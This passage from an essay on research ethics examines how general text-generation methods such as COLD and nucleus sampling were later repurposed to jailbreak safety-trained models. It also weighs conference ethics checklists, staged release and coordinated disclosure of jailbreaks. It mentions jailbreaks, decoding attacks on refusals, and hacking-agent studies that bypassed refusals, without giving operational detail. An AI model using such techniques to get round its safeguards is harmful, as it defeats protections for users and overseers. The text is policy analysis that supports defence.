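The figures are hard to compare because chairs at different conferences filled in the columns differently, and several conferences supplied no numbers. EMNLP 2021, which the table above omits, reported 76 papers reviewed and 145 conditionally accepted, which can't both be right if only reviewed papers could be conditionally accepted. EMNLP 2023 has two rejections in the column but none according to the remark beside it. The 51 conditional acceptances at ACL 2024 include papers with minor issues, and the EACL 2026 chair was unsure whether that conference had any. The count also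 leaves out some ethical rejections. In 2021, an area chair rejected a paper for ethical reasons during ordinary review, and the ethics chairs let the decision stand because they did not want to be the only people who could reject papers on those grounds.

The main problem with using these figures to study repurposing is that they aren't broken down by topic, so they don't show how often, if at all, reviewers raised dual use. ACL publishes them to help future chairs estimate their workload, which requires only a total.

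### Journals and conferences outside ACL

The author and reviewer guidelines of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) say more directly that most papers present general-purpose methods, while ethical concerns are easier to see in finished applications. They add that harm and benefit often come from many papers together, so "it is difficult to attribute the impact to an individual paper". DExperts is a good example of this difficulty.

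TMLR also expects a paper with a new attack to include defences or other ways to limit the damage, as is standard in computer security. Krishna and colleagues' paper on DIPPER would have met this requirement because it included a retrieval defence. The requirement does not apply to the papers on COLD and nucleus sampling, which did not present attacks. Such papers need only meet TMLR's general requirement to discuss possible harms "while avoiding excessive speculation", and in 2021 a warning about jailbreaks might well have counted as excessive.

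TMLR also advises authors to replace a harmful demonstration with a harmless one when the choice makes no difference to the method, for example by classifying birds instead of people's ethnicity. This avoids publishing a ready-made ethnicity classifier, but it doesn't change the method, and it makes the paper look safer to the next reviewer. COLD's demonstrations were about cats, football and washing hands.

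NeurIPS has changed its approach several times. In 2020 it began to require a statement on broader social impacts (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, 2021), and in April 2023 it adopted a code of ethics (NeurIPS, *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines*, 2024). The current handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) no longer requires a broader impacts section, but authors must still consider possible harms and complete a checklist. Ethics reviewers comment on flagged papers and authors can reply, but only the program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, and only in extreme cases. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) stresses that the review is not a punishment and that authors whose papers were rejected on these grounds received guidance and an invitation to resubmit.

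Under one NeurIPS rule, models with a high risk of later misuse or dual use should come with safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept. This would apply to a model like DIPPER, which people can download and run, but not to COLD or nucleus sampling, which are procedures for using somebody else's model.

Security conferences have more experience with such questions. USENIX, an association for computer systems research, required authors at its 2026 symposium to include a one-page appendix considering everyone whom the research or its publication might affect, "now and in the future". In its guidelines, USENIX discussed inventions with good and bad uses, such as software that helps both defenders and intruders find flaws in programs. It also acknowledged that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish.

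For 2027, USENIX has made the ethics appendix optional, though it strongly encourages one and can still reject papers on ethical grounds. It now expects work using established approaches to need little ethical analysis, and wants authors and reviewers to focus on new or substantial risks. This is close to ACL Rolling Review's standard of harm outside current norms, and both are weak at catching harm from methods that look routine.

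The 2026 guidelines also include a rare instruction that researchers who discover unexpected bad effects of their earlier work should document them and discuss what they have done about them. For a method like COLD, which was used against safety training long after any review, the easiest way to do this would be to add a dated note to the old paper.

### A checklist for dual use

Kaffee and colleagues wanted a separate set of questions on dual use, short enough to add to an existing checklist. They drew on research in medicine, where simple checklists did most to reduce human error. Their eight questions, slightly shortened, are:

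- C1: Did you state the intended use of the artefacts you create?
- C2: Can companies or governments use them for surveillance?
- C3: Can anyone use them for military purposes?
- C4: Can anyone use them to harm or oppress people, particularly marginalised groups?
- C5: Can anyone use them to manipulate people, for example through disinformation?
- C6: Did you use the resources of your institution, or others, to limit misuse?
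- C7: Has your institution given you ethics training that covered misuse?
- C8: Did your institution's ethics board review the artefacts for dual use and approve them?

Lent and colleagues object that this does not help people who work on the security of language models. They conclude that for such work the answer to C3, C4 and C5 "will typically be 'yes'". An attack that makes a model write hate speech can harm marginalised groups, as can many other attacks. If the answer is the same for every paper in an area, it can't guide anybody.

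The same seems to hold for general methods. Nucleus sampling, COLD and STRAP would all get a yes on C3, C4 and C5, since better machine-written text also helps armies, bullies and propagandists. Surveillance is less obvious, but AutoPrompt can turn a language model into a classifier with few labelled examples, which would be useful to a censor. An author could just as honestly answer no to all of these, on the ground that the method only chooses tokens or fills in blanks.

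C6 to C8 have a different weakness, because the answers depend largely on the author's employer. In Kaffee and colleagues' survey, 14% of respondents had no institutional support on dual use. Approval by a university board also gives little assurance. USENIX warns that such boards, which exist to protect study participants, are not expected to understand computer security well.

Kaffee and colleagues would reply that they never meant to sort papers into safe and dangerous ones. They call a checklist a starting point and suggest using it when choosing an idea as well as before publication. Authors who answer yes should then write a paragraph. If it is thoughtful, it has some value even if everyone else must write one too. That answers the objection for authors who use the questions to think, but it doesn't help a conference decide which papers deserve a closer look.

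Widder and Nafus argue that AI ethics checklists reflect the division of software into separate modules and shift responsibility away from its creator. This is clearest with general methods. The developer of a decoding method can say that harm depends on the model, the company that runs the model can say that it depends on the user, and both may have filled in their checklists correctly.

Ethics review would work better with more specific questions. Authors could be asked which existing safeguard their method might weaken, such as refusals, a detector or a spam filter, and whether they tested this. Few authors could have given a useful answer about refusals in 2019, but anyone who publishes a decoding method or a paraphraser in 2026 can, because the safeguards now exist and several are free to download. Many papers would still have nothing to report, but the answers would at least distinguish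 a parser from a paraphraser.

### The problem of rare cases

Even with good questions, ethics reviewers can flag far more harmless papers than harmful ones, because few papers are later repurposed for attacks. Suppose, hypothetically, that a conference receives 8,000 submissions and 16 of them will be repurposed this way. If reviewers recognise 70% of these 16 and wrongly flag 10% of the others, they will flag about 11 papers correctly and 798 wrongly.

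| | Later repurposed | Not repurposed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 11 | 798 | about 810 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 7,186 | 7,191 |
| Total | 16 | 7,984 | 8,000 |

About 11 of some 810 flags are right, or 1.4%. In general, if b is the share of papers that people will repurpose, s the share of these that reviewers catch and f the share of the others that they wrongly flag, then

share of correct flags = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

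Because b is only 0.2%, the share of correct flags depends almost entirely on f, the rate at which reviewers wrongly flag harmless papers. Raising s from 70% to 100% increases that share only from 1.4% to 2.0%. With s at 70%, reviewers could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless paper in 700 if half of the flags were to be correct. Even 70% is generous, given how few researchers named attacks on safeguards when surveyed about misuse.

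A question that nearly everyone answers yes to is even less useful for finding work that will be repurposed. If 95% of authors whose work is later repurposed and 90% of the others say yes, the conference gets about 7,200 yeses. Of the papers behind those answers, 0.21% are later repurposed, compared with 0.20% of papers picked at random.

A second check by an ethics reviewer makes the flags more accurate. If this reviewer has the same error rates and judges independently, about 8 of the 16 papers that matter stay flagged and the other half are missed. About 80 harmless papers also stay flagged, so one flag in eleven is correct. Assuming independence overstates the benefit of the second check, because a harmless paper that looks suspicious to one reader will often look suspicious to the next.

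Whether these odds are acceptable depends on what a flag requires. If authors only have to write three more sentences, 800 false alarms are little more than a nuisance. If they have to withhold their code, the conference would block about 70 harmless releases for every one that warranted concern. The example is therefore a strong argument against strict measures for general methods, but only a weak one against asking for a better paragraph.

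### Reviewing COLD with hindsight

Suppose an ethics reviewer reading COLD in 2022 knew that researchers would adapt it in 2024 to test safety-trained models for jailbreaks. What should the review require?

Rejection would have achieved very little, because the preprint was already public and the authors could have submitted the paper elsewhere. It would also have penalized them for misuse that other people had not yet committed, even though the paper was a useful contribution to controllable generation.

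Withholding the code sounds more proportionate, but it would not have prevented the one conversion into an attack tool the reviewer knows about, because COLD's first author took part in it and hardly needed a public copy. Others could have rebuilt the method from its equations with some effort. People who wanted to write stories under constraints would have lost a working program.

The reviewer might ask for a version of COLD that accepts only approved goals, such as fluency and required keywords. That would remove COLD's main advantage, its openness to new goals. Anyone with the code could also undo the restriction by writing one new function. A licence against harmful use would have been easy to add, but a sensible one would have allowed the 2024 adaptation, which was made to assess safety.

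A reviewer who knew this should have asked for a change to the text, replacing the appendix's general warning with something closer to the following points. A user can supply a harmful goal as easily as a harmless one. The method needs access to a model's inner workings, so it mainly threatens models that people can download. Anyone who plans to release a safety-trained model for download should therefore test it against this kind of search first.

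Even with perfect foresight, a reviewer could have made only this modest request. It might have given developers a reason to run such tests about a year earlier, if they had read the appendix of a paper about constrained story writing. A reviewer without hindsight could have asked for the first two points in 2022, because both follow from the method itself. A reviewer who had read the InstructGPT paper and thought about where it would lead could also have asked for the third, but that is a lot to expect from a volunteer with several other papers to review.

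The 2024 paper is far easier to review because its abstract describes an attack on safety-trained models, and reviewers don't have to predict whether the method could be misused. A conference can reasonably ask for defences or for evidence that the researchers warned developers. ACL's disclosure rule also separates explicit attacks from other work, since it covers only "a specific and previously unpublished adversarial technique" (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024, *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics*).

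### What review can do for general methods

The best reason to keep asking about misuse is that the question may change research before review. ACL Rolling Review urges authors to read the checklist early for this reason. Lent and colleagues describe two cases in security research where thinking ahead made a practical difference. One team studying how to extract private training data planted fake records and targeted those, so that no real person's data was at risk. Another kept its attacks away from live systems. Both teams knew they were building attacks and could see whom they might hurt, but researchers working on a decoding method have much less information to help them foresee harm.

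The habit of discussing ethics also spreads slowly. Of the 80 peer-reviewed security papers that Lent and colleagues examined, 41 did not discuss ethics at all. Some of these date from 2019 and 2020, before most of the current rules, but the number is still striking for a field that studies attacks. If review has not made discussing ethics routine in that field, it is unlikely to have done so among people who work on story generation.

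Written statements also leave a record. When a method turns up in an attack, other researchers can learn from a specific warning written years before which properties made it useful and which related methods to test. So far the record has little detail. The statements are often too general to be useful, the figures on ethics review aren't broken down by topic, and at NeurIPS an accepted paper's authors decide whether anyone else may read its ethics review. ACL could easily improve its part by adding a column for dual use to the page of figures, which its ethics committee set up itself, according to ACL's *2026Q1 Reports* (2026).

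Conferences have the most influence over artefacts, because authors who want a paper accepted have a reason to change a licence, improve the documentation or hold back a trained model. Other rules favour release. ACL's publication policy treats announcing code or data and then failing to provide it as a breach of scientific integrity. USENIX makes acceptance conditional on the public release of every submitted artefact that can be made public, with an exception for those that attackers could use. Both rules exist mainly so that others can check the results, but an ethics reviewer who wants something held back has to raise it before the authors have promised to release it.

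Preprints limit what ethics review can prevent. NeurIPS and ACL both let authors post papers before review, so a conference often judges a method that is already public. Review can still affect the trained models and polished software that some authors release only on acceptance, and it can improve the version that most people will cite later. But the part of a general method that others reuse is its equations, and review can't withdraw those once they are public, so it can hardly serve as a barrier for such methods.

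Reviewers' time is also limited. ACL estimates that about 4% of submissions get a full ethics review, at around 2.5 papers per ethics reviewer. For the 17,087 submissions of May 2026, that means about 680 reviews and 270 reviewers. In the invented example, the normal load for 8,000 submissions would be 320 reviews, and the 810 new flags would more than triple it. In July 2026, NeurIPS gave its ethics reviewers up to five papers each and a main period of 15 days, the first six of which overlapped with ICML, another conference that many of them would want to attend. Standard replies can save some work. At ACL's 2021 conference, 110 of the 195 papers that received an ethics review fell into a few common categories, and the committee answered these with prepared text. This is hard to extend to repurposing, because a prepared paragraph on misuse would be too vague to help anyone.

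Some researchers fear that the questions will discourage good work. One of Kaffee and colleagues' respondents wrote, "Please don't ruin science." The worry is more serious for general methods than for most others, because the generality that makes them useful also makes them open to misuse. Authors may also learn that a paragraph is more likely to be flagged if it discusses possible harms frankly. NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward authors who are open about such harms, which is the right policy, but authors cannot be sure that every reviewer has read it. The questions are unlikely to discourage much good work as long as the worst outcome is a request to rewrite a paragraph.

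Ethics review also burdens the wrong people. Alikhani and Prabhakaran had to remind reviewers that papers do not need an ethics review merely because they use data, involve annotators, deal with a sensitive topic or discuss ethics. Researchers who study hate speech or minority languages therefore have to answer questions that inventors of sampling methods are never asked. Adding dual use as a reason to flag papers could make this worse, since reviewers would probably apply it first to topics that already look sensitive. Asking everyone who submits a method for generating or rewriting text about its safeguards would spread the work more fairly. It would also cover the papers that people have actually repurposed, which used no annotators for their main contribution and no private data.

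## Staged release and disclosure

Conferences often judge methods that are already public, so the more important decisions come earlier, when authors choose what to release, to whom and when. Staged release means publishing a model or other artefact in steps, or to selected people first, while watching for misuse. Coordinated disclosure means telling the people who can fix a weakness about it before publishing it, usually on an agreed date. Both practices allow time to prepare, but the delay is useful only if somebody builds a defence before somebody else rebuilds or rediscovers what was withheld.

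### What authors can hold back

Trained weights are the easiest thing to withhold, because nobody can work them out from a paper. How long this delays an imitator depends on how hard it is to make a substitute. Without the weights of DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter model, an imitator would have had to collect parallel translations of novels and pay for a large training run. But others could have trained effective replacements for the small models in DExperts within minutes, so withholding those weights would have delayed them very little. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can also monitor how customers use it, close accounts and withdraw the model, but it loses all of these options once people can download the weights.

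Withholding data slows people down if the data took a lot of work to make. Krishna and colleagues filtered STRAP's 75,000 sentence pairs out of a much larger public collection, and others could have done the same. Human ratings take longer to replace, and their owner can share them with named researchers under agreed conditions.

A good programmer can rebuild withheld attack code in days or weeks, and anyone with a coding agent can do it faster. Withholding the code may even hurt defenders. Lent and colleagues argue that criminals will always find time to rebuild an attack, but defenders are short of time.

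A prompt can be an entire attack, and offenders do paste in prompts they find, so delaying publication gives developers a head start. But a prompt is only a few lines of text, so one careless recipient can make it public.

Unlike model weights, an idea cannot be withheld once the paper describing it is published, so its author can only delay publication. Nucleus sampling can be described in one sentence, and a programmer who understands that sentence can implement it. COLD's equations are longer, but a programmer can implement the method from them too, and there were no weights to withhold because COLD runs on other people's models. Staged release is therefore least useful for the general methods that researchers later used against safety training.

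### GPT-2 and Grover

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and published only the smallest of its four versions. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. It also withheld the training data and training code. OpenAI released the other three versions over the next nine months, so that it and outside researchers could study the effects of each before the next came out.

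| Date in 2019 | Largest version available to the public |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters |
| 3 May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

During the staged release of GPT-2, OpenAI gave a few research institutions access to the larger versions. It published the results in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Researchers at Cornell had people rate the credibility of generated texts out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, so the version released in August was already almost as credible as the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse.

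Critics objected from the start to OpenAI's decision to withhold its largest model. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused the company of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science. The delay also depended on others not releasing their own versions. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced a rebuilt version in June but decided against releasing it after talking to OpenAI. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students, released theirs on 22 August after using cloud computing worth about $50,000. By then OpenAI had withheld the model for 27 weeks, and it released the model itself 11 weeks later.

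The lack of misuse may mean that the precautions worked, or that GPT-2 was too weak to be worth a propagandist's time. The second explanation seems likelier because there was no visible surge in misuse after November either, but a staged release has no control group that could confirm it.

Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released Grover in May 2019 because they thought defenders needed access to the model, whereas OpenAI had wanted to give defenders time before everyone had its model. In their tests, Grover recognised its own articles with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best other detectors. They estimated that training the largest version cost about $25,000, which a serious propagandist could afford. Even so, they published only the two smaller versions at first and asked researchers to apply for the largest.

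The release plans for GPT-2 and Grover did not cover decoding. OpenAI published its code for sampling text from GPT-2 on the first day. The Grover team put its largest model behind an application form, but nucleus sampling, the method Grover used to write its articles, had been public since April. Ari Holtzman worked on both Grover and nucleus sampling. Restricting access to the model was a sensible way to handle fake news, the danger everyone had in mind, but it did not address a use of decoding settings that nobody had thought of yet.

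### Release decisions in 2026

Companies now stage releases by user and by ability more than by model size. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of government-vetted partners from 26 June 2026 and opened it to the public on 9 July, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research. OpenAI said it had restricted the preview at the government's request. Within hours, Britain's AI Security Institute nevertheless found universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide variety of harmful cyber requests. In September, OpenAI announced a broad release of its Astra model but reserved the strongest cybersecurity abilities for trusted testers at first, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports. The model had reached what OpenAI calls a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity.

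A hosted release is also reversible, unlike the release of a model that people can download. Days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government shut down access to it because of an alleged jailbreak, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models altogether in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable but wants companies to slow down at what he considers the most dangerous stage. He proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators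 who work inside the companies, and that would limit how fast AI may improve itself and pace development at the frontier.

Little of this applies to a university group with a new paraphraser. The group can require an application for the weights, as the Grover team did, but it has no customers to monitor and no staff to keep vetting applicants for years. It can't use an application form for a decoding method, which has no weights to withhold.

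### Disclosure in computer security

A security researcher who finds a flaw first reports it privately to the vendor, the company that makes the product. The researcher keeps the flaw secret while the vendor confirms it and prepares a fix. On an agreed date, one or both of them publish the details and advice on protecting affected systems. An international standard, ISO 29147, covers this process. When a flaw affects several vendors, a coordinator can help. The best-known coordinator, CERT/CC, has passed on reports, helped arrange fixes and organized publication since 1988.

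The waiting period exists because attackers act quickly. Lent and colleagues cite a 2022 industry report that found attackers exploited more than half of the widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. Publication is equally important because it lets customers check their own systems, and a known publication date gives the vendor a reason to act. Security researchers have mostly rejected permanent secrecy because it is hard to maintain and makes people feel safer than they are.

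### Where it fits language models badly

Coordinated disclosure starts with reporting a known weakness to a vendor, but a general method has no vendor. When Qin and colleagues published COLD in February 2022, nobody had yet found a safeguard that it broke, so they had no weakness to report. Even a generous 90-day embargo would have ended in May, six months before ChatGPT's release.

The weakness described in an attack paper can affect too many vendors to notify easily. For one as widespread as shallow safety training, a researcher would have to contact companies, universities and anyone else who has released an affected model. Lent and colleagues point out that disclosure depends on personal communication, which doesn't scale, while NLP rewards researchers for testing as many models as possible. Businesses that build products on a model need to know too. In May, *Policy Pulse* (2026) raised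 the question of what a disclosure window means when the affected surface is "every API consumer", that is, everyone whose software calls the model. Each extra recipient also makes a leak more likely. If 50 recipients each have an independent 1% chance of leaking a report, the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

Another problem is that nobody can recall released weights. Something similar happened with data when researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a data set for training image models. Its makers took it offline, but models trained on it already existed, and their developers had to decide whether to retrain them or accept the risk. Lent and colleagues still see value in warning users, who can add their own protections or switch to another model.

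A repair may be partial. A vendor can usually test whether a programming error is gone, including one in the software that runs a language model, but it is harder to tell whether a weakness in the model's refusals is fixed. The 2024 repair for shallow safety training still let some attacks on decoding settings through, and it isn't obvious how rare successful attacks should become before an embargo ends.

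Google excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme for a similar reason, saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both are right in some cases. A company can often block a particular trick quickly, and a weakness in how it trains refusals takes longer to fix, but neither is a reason to refuse a report.

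### What researchers report

Researchers sometimes disclose attacks to model developers. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI how outsiders could extract part of a commercial model, and published after the company had responded and reduced the risk. Lent and colleagues looked for statements of such disclosure in 80 peer-reviewed papers on NLP security from 2019 to 2024 and found none. Of the 80 papers, 41 did not discuss ethics. In 36%, the code was unavailable because the researchers had not published any, or their link was broken or led to an empty project.

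These figures cover only the disclosures that authors reported, and some may have informed a developer without mentioning it. The sample is fairly large for the field, since a broader search found only about 200 such papers at ACL venues, including 70 of the 80 sampled. If we treat the sample as random, finding none in 80 papers is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7% (a 95% upper bound), so reported disclosure was rare at best.

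The choice of targets partly explains the lack of reported disclosure. In many of the papers, researchers attacked small models they had trained themselves, so they had nobody to notify. In others, they attacked BERT or RoBERTa, which Google and Meta still distribute, though notifying Google about BERT in 2023 might not have changed much. But papers on newer commercial models did not report any disclosure either, even though the researchers knew which company to contact.

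Publishing an attack without its code discloses too little. Researchers commonly justify publishing attacks by the need to raise awareness, but defenders who know about an attack still have little to test a repair with until they rebuild the attack themselves.

A survey of a neighbouring field, *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025; revised 2026), found the same gap. It examined 54 papers on AI agents that break into computer systems on their own. In nine of them, the researchers deliberately bypassed a model's refusals, and none of the nine mentioned telling the model's provider. With only nine papers, a true reporting rate as high as 28% could still produce none. In three other papers, the researchers chose a model because its safeguards were weak.

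Researchers in this field know how disclosure works. Only one paper found a new flaw in conventional software, and its researchers reported the flaw to the vendor. Researchers on three other papers told a provider about dangerous abilities they had observed. Happe and Cito conclude that researchers regard getting past refusals as a by-product of making an agent work, not as a finding. They trace this habit to the two papers that started the field, one of which they wrote.

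Of the 54 papers, 57% acknowledged that others could misuse the work, but only 15% included a concrete countermeasure. Far more (91%) described precautions that protected the experiment itself, such as running the agent in an isolated network. Authors published the full code for 21 of the agents, and in only four cases did they withhold it or restrict access for stated security reasons. Authors who released code or prompts discussed misuse more often than those who did not (70% against 44%), so carelessness alone does not explain the releases.

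### Somewhere to send the report

Researchers who want to report a jailbreak may have nowhere to send it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete way to report one in August 2026. For jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, both companies required researchers to apply to a programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars researchers from disclosing even weaknesses that the company has already fixed, unless the company consents. A researcher who finds that a jailbreak also works on a competitor's model may not be free to warn that competitor.

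Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks is much closer to normal security practice. Anyone can report a jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing, and inform other affected companies. The programme followed the government's intervention over Fable 5. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programmes they have. Barton-Cooper sent a serious jailbreak to SpaceXAI's safety address in October 2025 and received an automated reply.

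Barton-Cooper and Gleave are not neutral, since both have had reports ignored or disputed, and Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for developers. But the terms they cite are published, so anyone can check them. They also suggest a legal reason for the silence, which is that a company's record of a risk could become evidence in a later negligence suit.

Several proposals would replace these arrangements with shared ones. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for standard flaw reports with rules of engagement for researchers, broad disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a system that distributes reports to everyone affected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would grade each jailbreak by a common standard, notify all affected developers and the relevant authorities at once, and let the researcher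 publish after a limited embargo. Parts of this system already exist. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that feeds reports directly into CERT/CC's process, and Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, has published a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks.

A clearinghouse would work well for flaws that affect many vendors, but it would do nothing about released weights that cannot be recalled. It also would not have helped with the original COLD paper, because its forms are for reporting which model fails and how badly.

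MLCommons had to decide what to publish about its jailbreak benchmark, which used attacks that were mostly public already. Maple and colleagues treated each disclosure as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm instead of the typical one. Their criteria included how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether the content had any lawful use, and whether attackers lacked information or materials. They published their scoring rules, error rates and overall results for each model, but withheld the exact prompts, the code and the list of attacks, which authorised auditors can see.

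Withholding a list of attacks has two benefits, even if the attacks are already published. Attackers don't get a tested selection, and developers can't train a model on the test. Maple and colleagues also withheld each model's results for individual kinds of harm, because their automated judges still made too many mistakes for the team to give honest margins of error. They did not want to say that a named model was weak on, for example, child sexual exploitation without being sure. Researchers could follow the same rule in ordinary attack papers without losing anything.

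### Two discoveries in cryptography

Anthropic published one of its 2026 discoveries in cryptography and withheld nearly all details of another. The published one, an attack on the digital signature scheme HAWK, appeared on 28 July in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had taken about 60 hours to find it. PostQuantum.com reported that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after publication.

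Publishing the attack on HAWK was safe because the scheme was only a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute, and no production system used it, as eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* notes. Its designers could therefore withdraw it without affecting any users. The claim was also easy to check. Green (2026) explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* that other people can be sent the code, run it against a weaker version of the scheme, and see whether it recovers the keys. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green also writes that this is the best time to find out which new algorithms are weak, because the internet is just now moving to them.

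On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly disclosed weaknesses in cryptography that already protects the internet. They had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. Before the disclosure, they told the US government and consulted it on what to make public and when. They left the methods and the exact dates of discovery out of their statement. They say the threat is not immediate and urge everyone to move to the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. The two companies have brought their own move forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

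Secrecy could work here because people can protect themselves without knowing the attack. They only have to replace the old algorithms, and the replacements are ready. But secrecy probably won't last long. If two companies found the weaknesses independently, a third group may do so as well, especially now that the announcement has given it a reason to look. Suppose, for illustration, that outsiders have a 10% chance of succeeding in any given month. The chance that the attack stays secret for n months is then 0.9ⁿ, which is 48% after seven months and 2% after three years. A migration planned over several years would almost certainly finish too late, but a faster one would have a reasonable chance of finishing in time.

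| | HAWK | December findings | Jailbreak of a hosted chatbot | New decoding method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone rely on the affected system? | No | Yes | Yes | No affected system known yet |
| Who can act? | Its designers | Everyone who uses the old algorithms | The company that runs it | Nobody in particular |
| Is a replacement ready? | Not needed | Yes | Rarely, but the company can add a partial fix | Not applicable |
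| Can they act without knowing the method? | Not needed | Yes | Hardly, as they must test the fix | No |

NLP research does meet HAWK's conditions when the target is a newly proposed defence. When Krishna and colleagues proposed the retrieval defence in 2023, no company was known to depend on it, so other researchers could show in public that repeated paraphrasing weakens it. The same applies to a new watermark or way of training refusals. Researchers should attack such proposals openly before a school or company depends on them.

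The December conditions are much rarer in NLP. A developer who learns only that a serious jailbreak exists has no other proven kind of refusal to switch to. The developer needs the details, so private disclosure to the company is more useful than a public warning without them. A general method doesn't meet the conditions for either kind of disclosure, because it isn't an attack when it is published and is already widely known by the time someone uses it in one.

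### Who owes what

Researchers have relatively few obligations when they publish a general method. They can't warn a vendor about a weakness nobody has found, and delaying publication when there is no one to notify only slows other researchers. They can describe what access the method needs and which existing safeguards it might affect. If they have trained a large model that would already evade a detector, they should consider giving it to detector developers first. If an attack later builds on their work, it is reasonable to expect them to add a dated note to the preprint and the code page.

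Most of the duty falls on the author of the attack, who knows the target, has evidence that the attack works and chooses the publication date. Lent and colleagues recommend contacting those affected 60 to 90 days before any publication and recording this in the paper. For downloadable models, they suggest a reasonable attempt at contact, such as an e-mail to the developers or a notice on the platform that hosts the model. Publication has to include preprints, since a warning sent after an arXiv posting is not advance notice. Writing 20 messages after attacking 20 models is tedious but takes far less effort than the experiments did. A message to the author of the borrowed method would also make the dated note possible.

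A publication venue's role in disclosure is to ask authors what they did. Four of the six security conferences that Happe and Cito compared call for coordinated disclosure in some circumstances, and all six can reject papers on ethical grounds. Happe and Cito doubt that such rules will change much, because authors can satisfy most of them by writing about harm without preventing any. That is harder to do when a venue asks factual questions, such as whom the authors notified, on what date, and, if they notified nobody, why not.

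An early answer would also spare reviewers a dilemma that Lent and colleagues take from earlier work on security ethics. A reviewer who works for a company reads a confidential manuscript that reveals a serious flaw in the company's product. The reviewer must either betray the authors by telling the employer or leave the product's users at risk by keeping quiet. The reviewer avoids this choice if the authors have already told the company.

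ACL's existing disclosure rule covers specific new attacks, which seems like the right limit. If ACL also asked about disclosure for every paper on a decoding method or paraphraser, nearly all authors would truthfully answer that they had nobody to notify.
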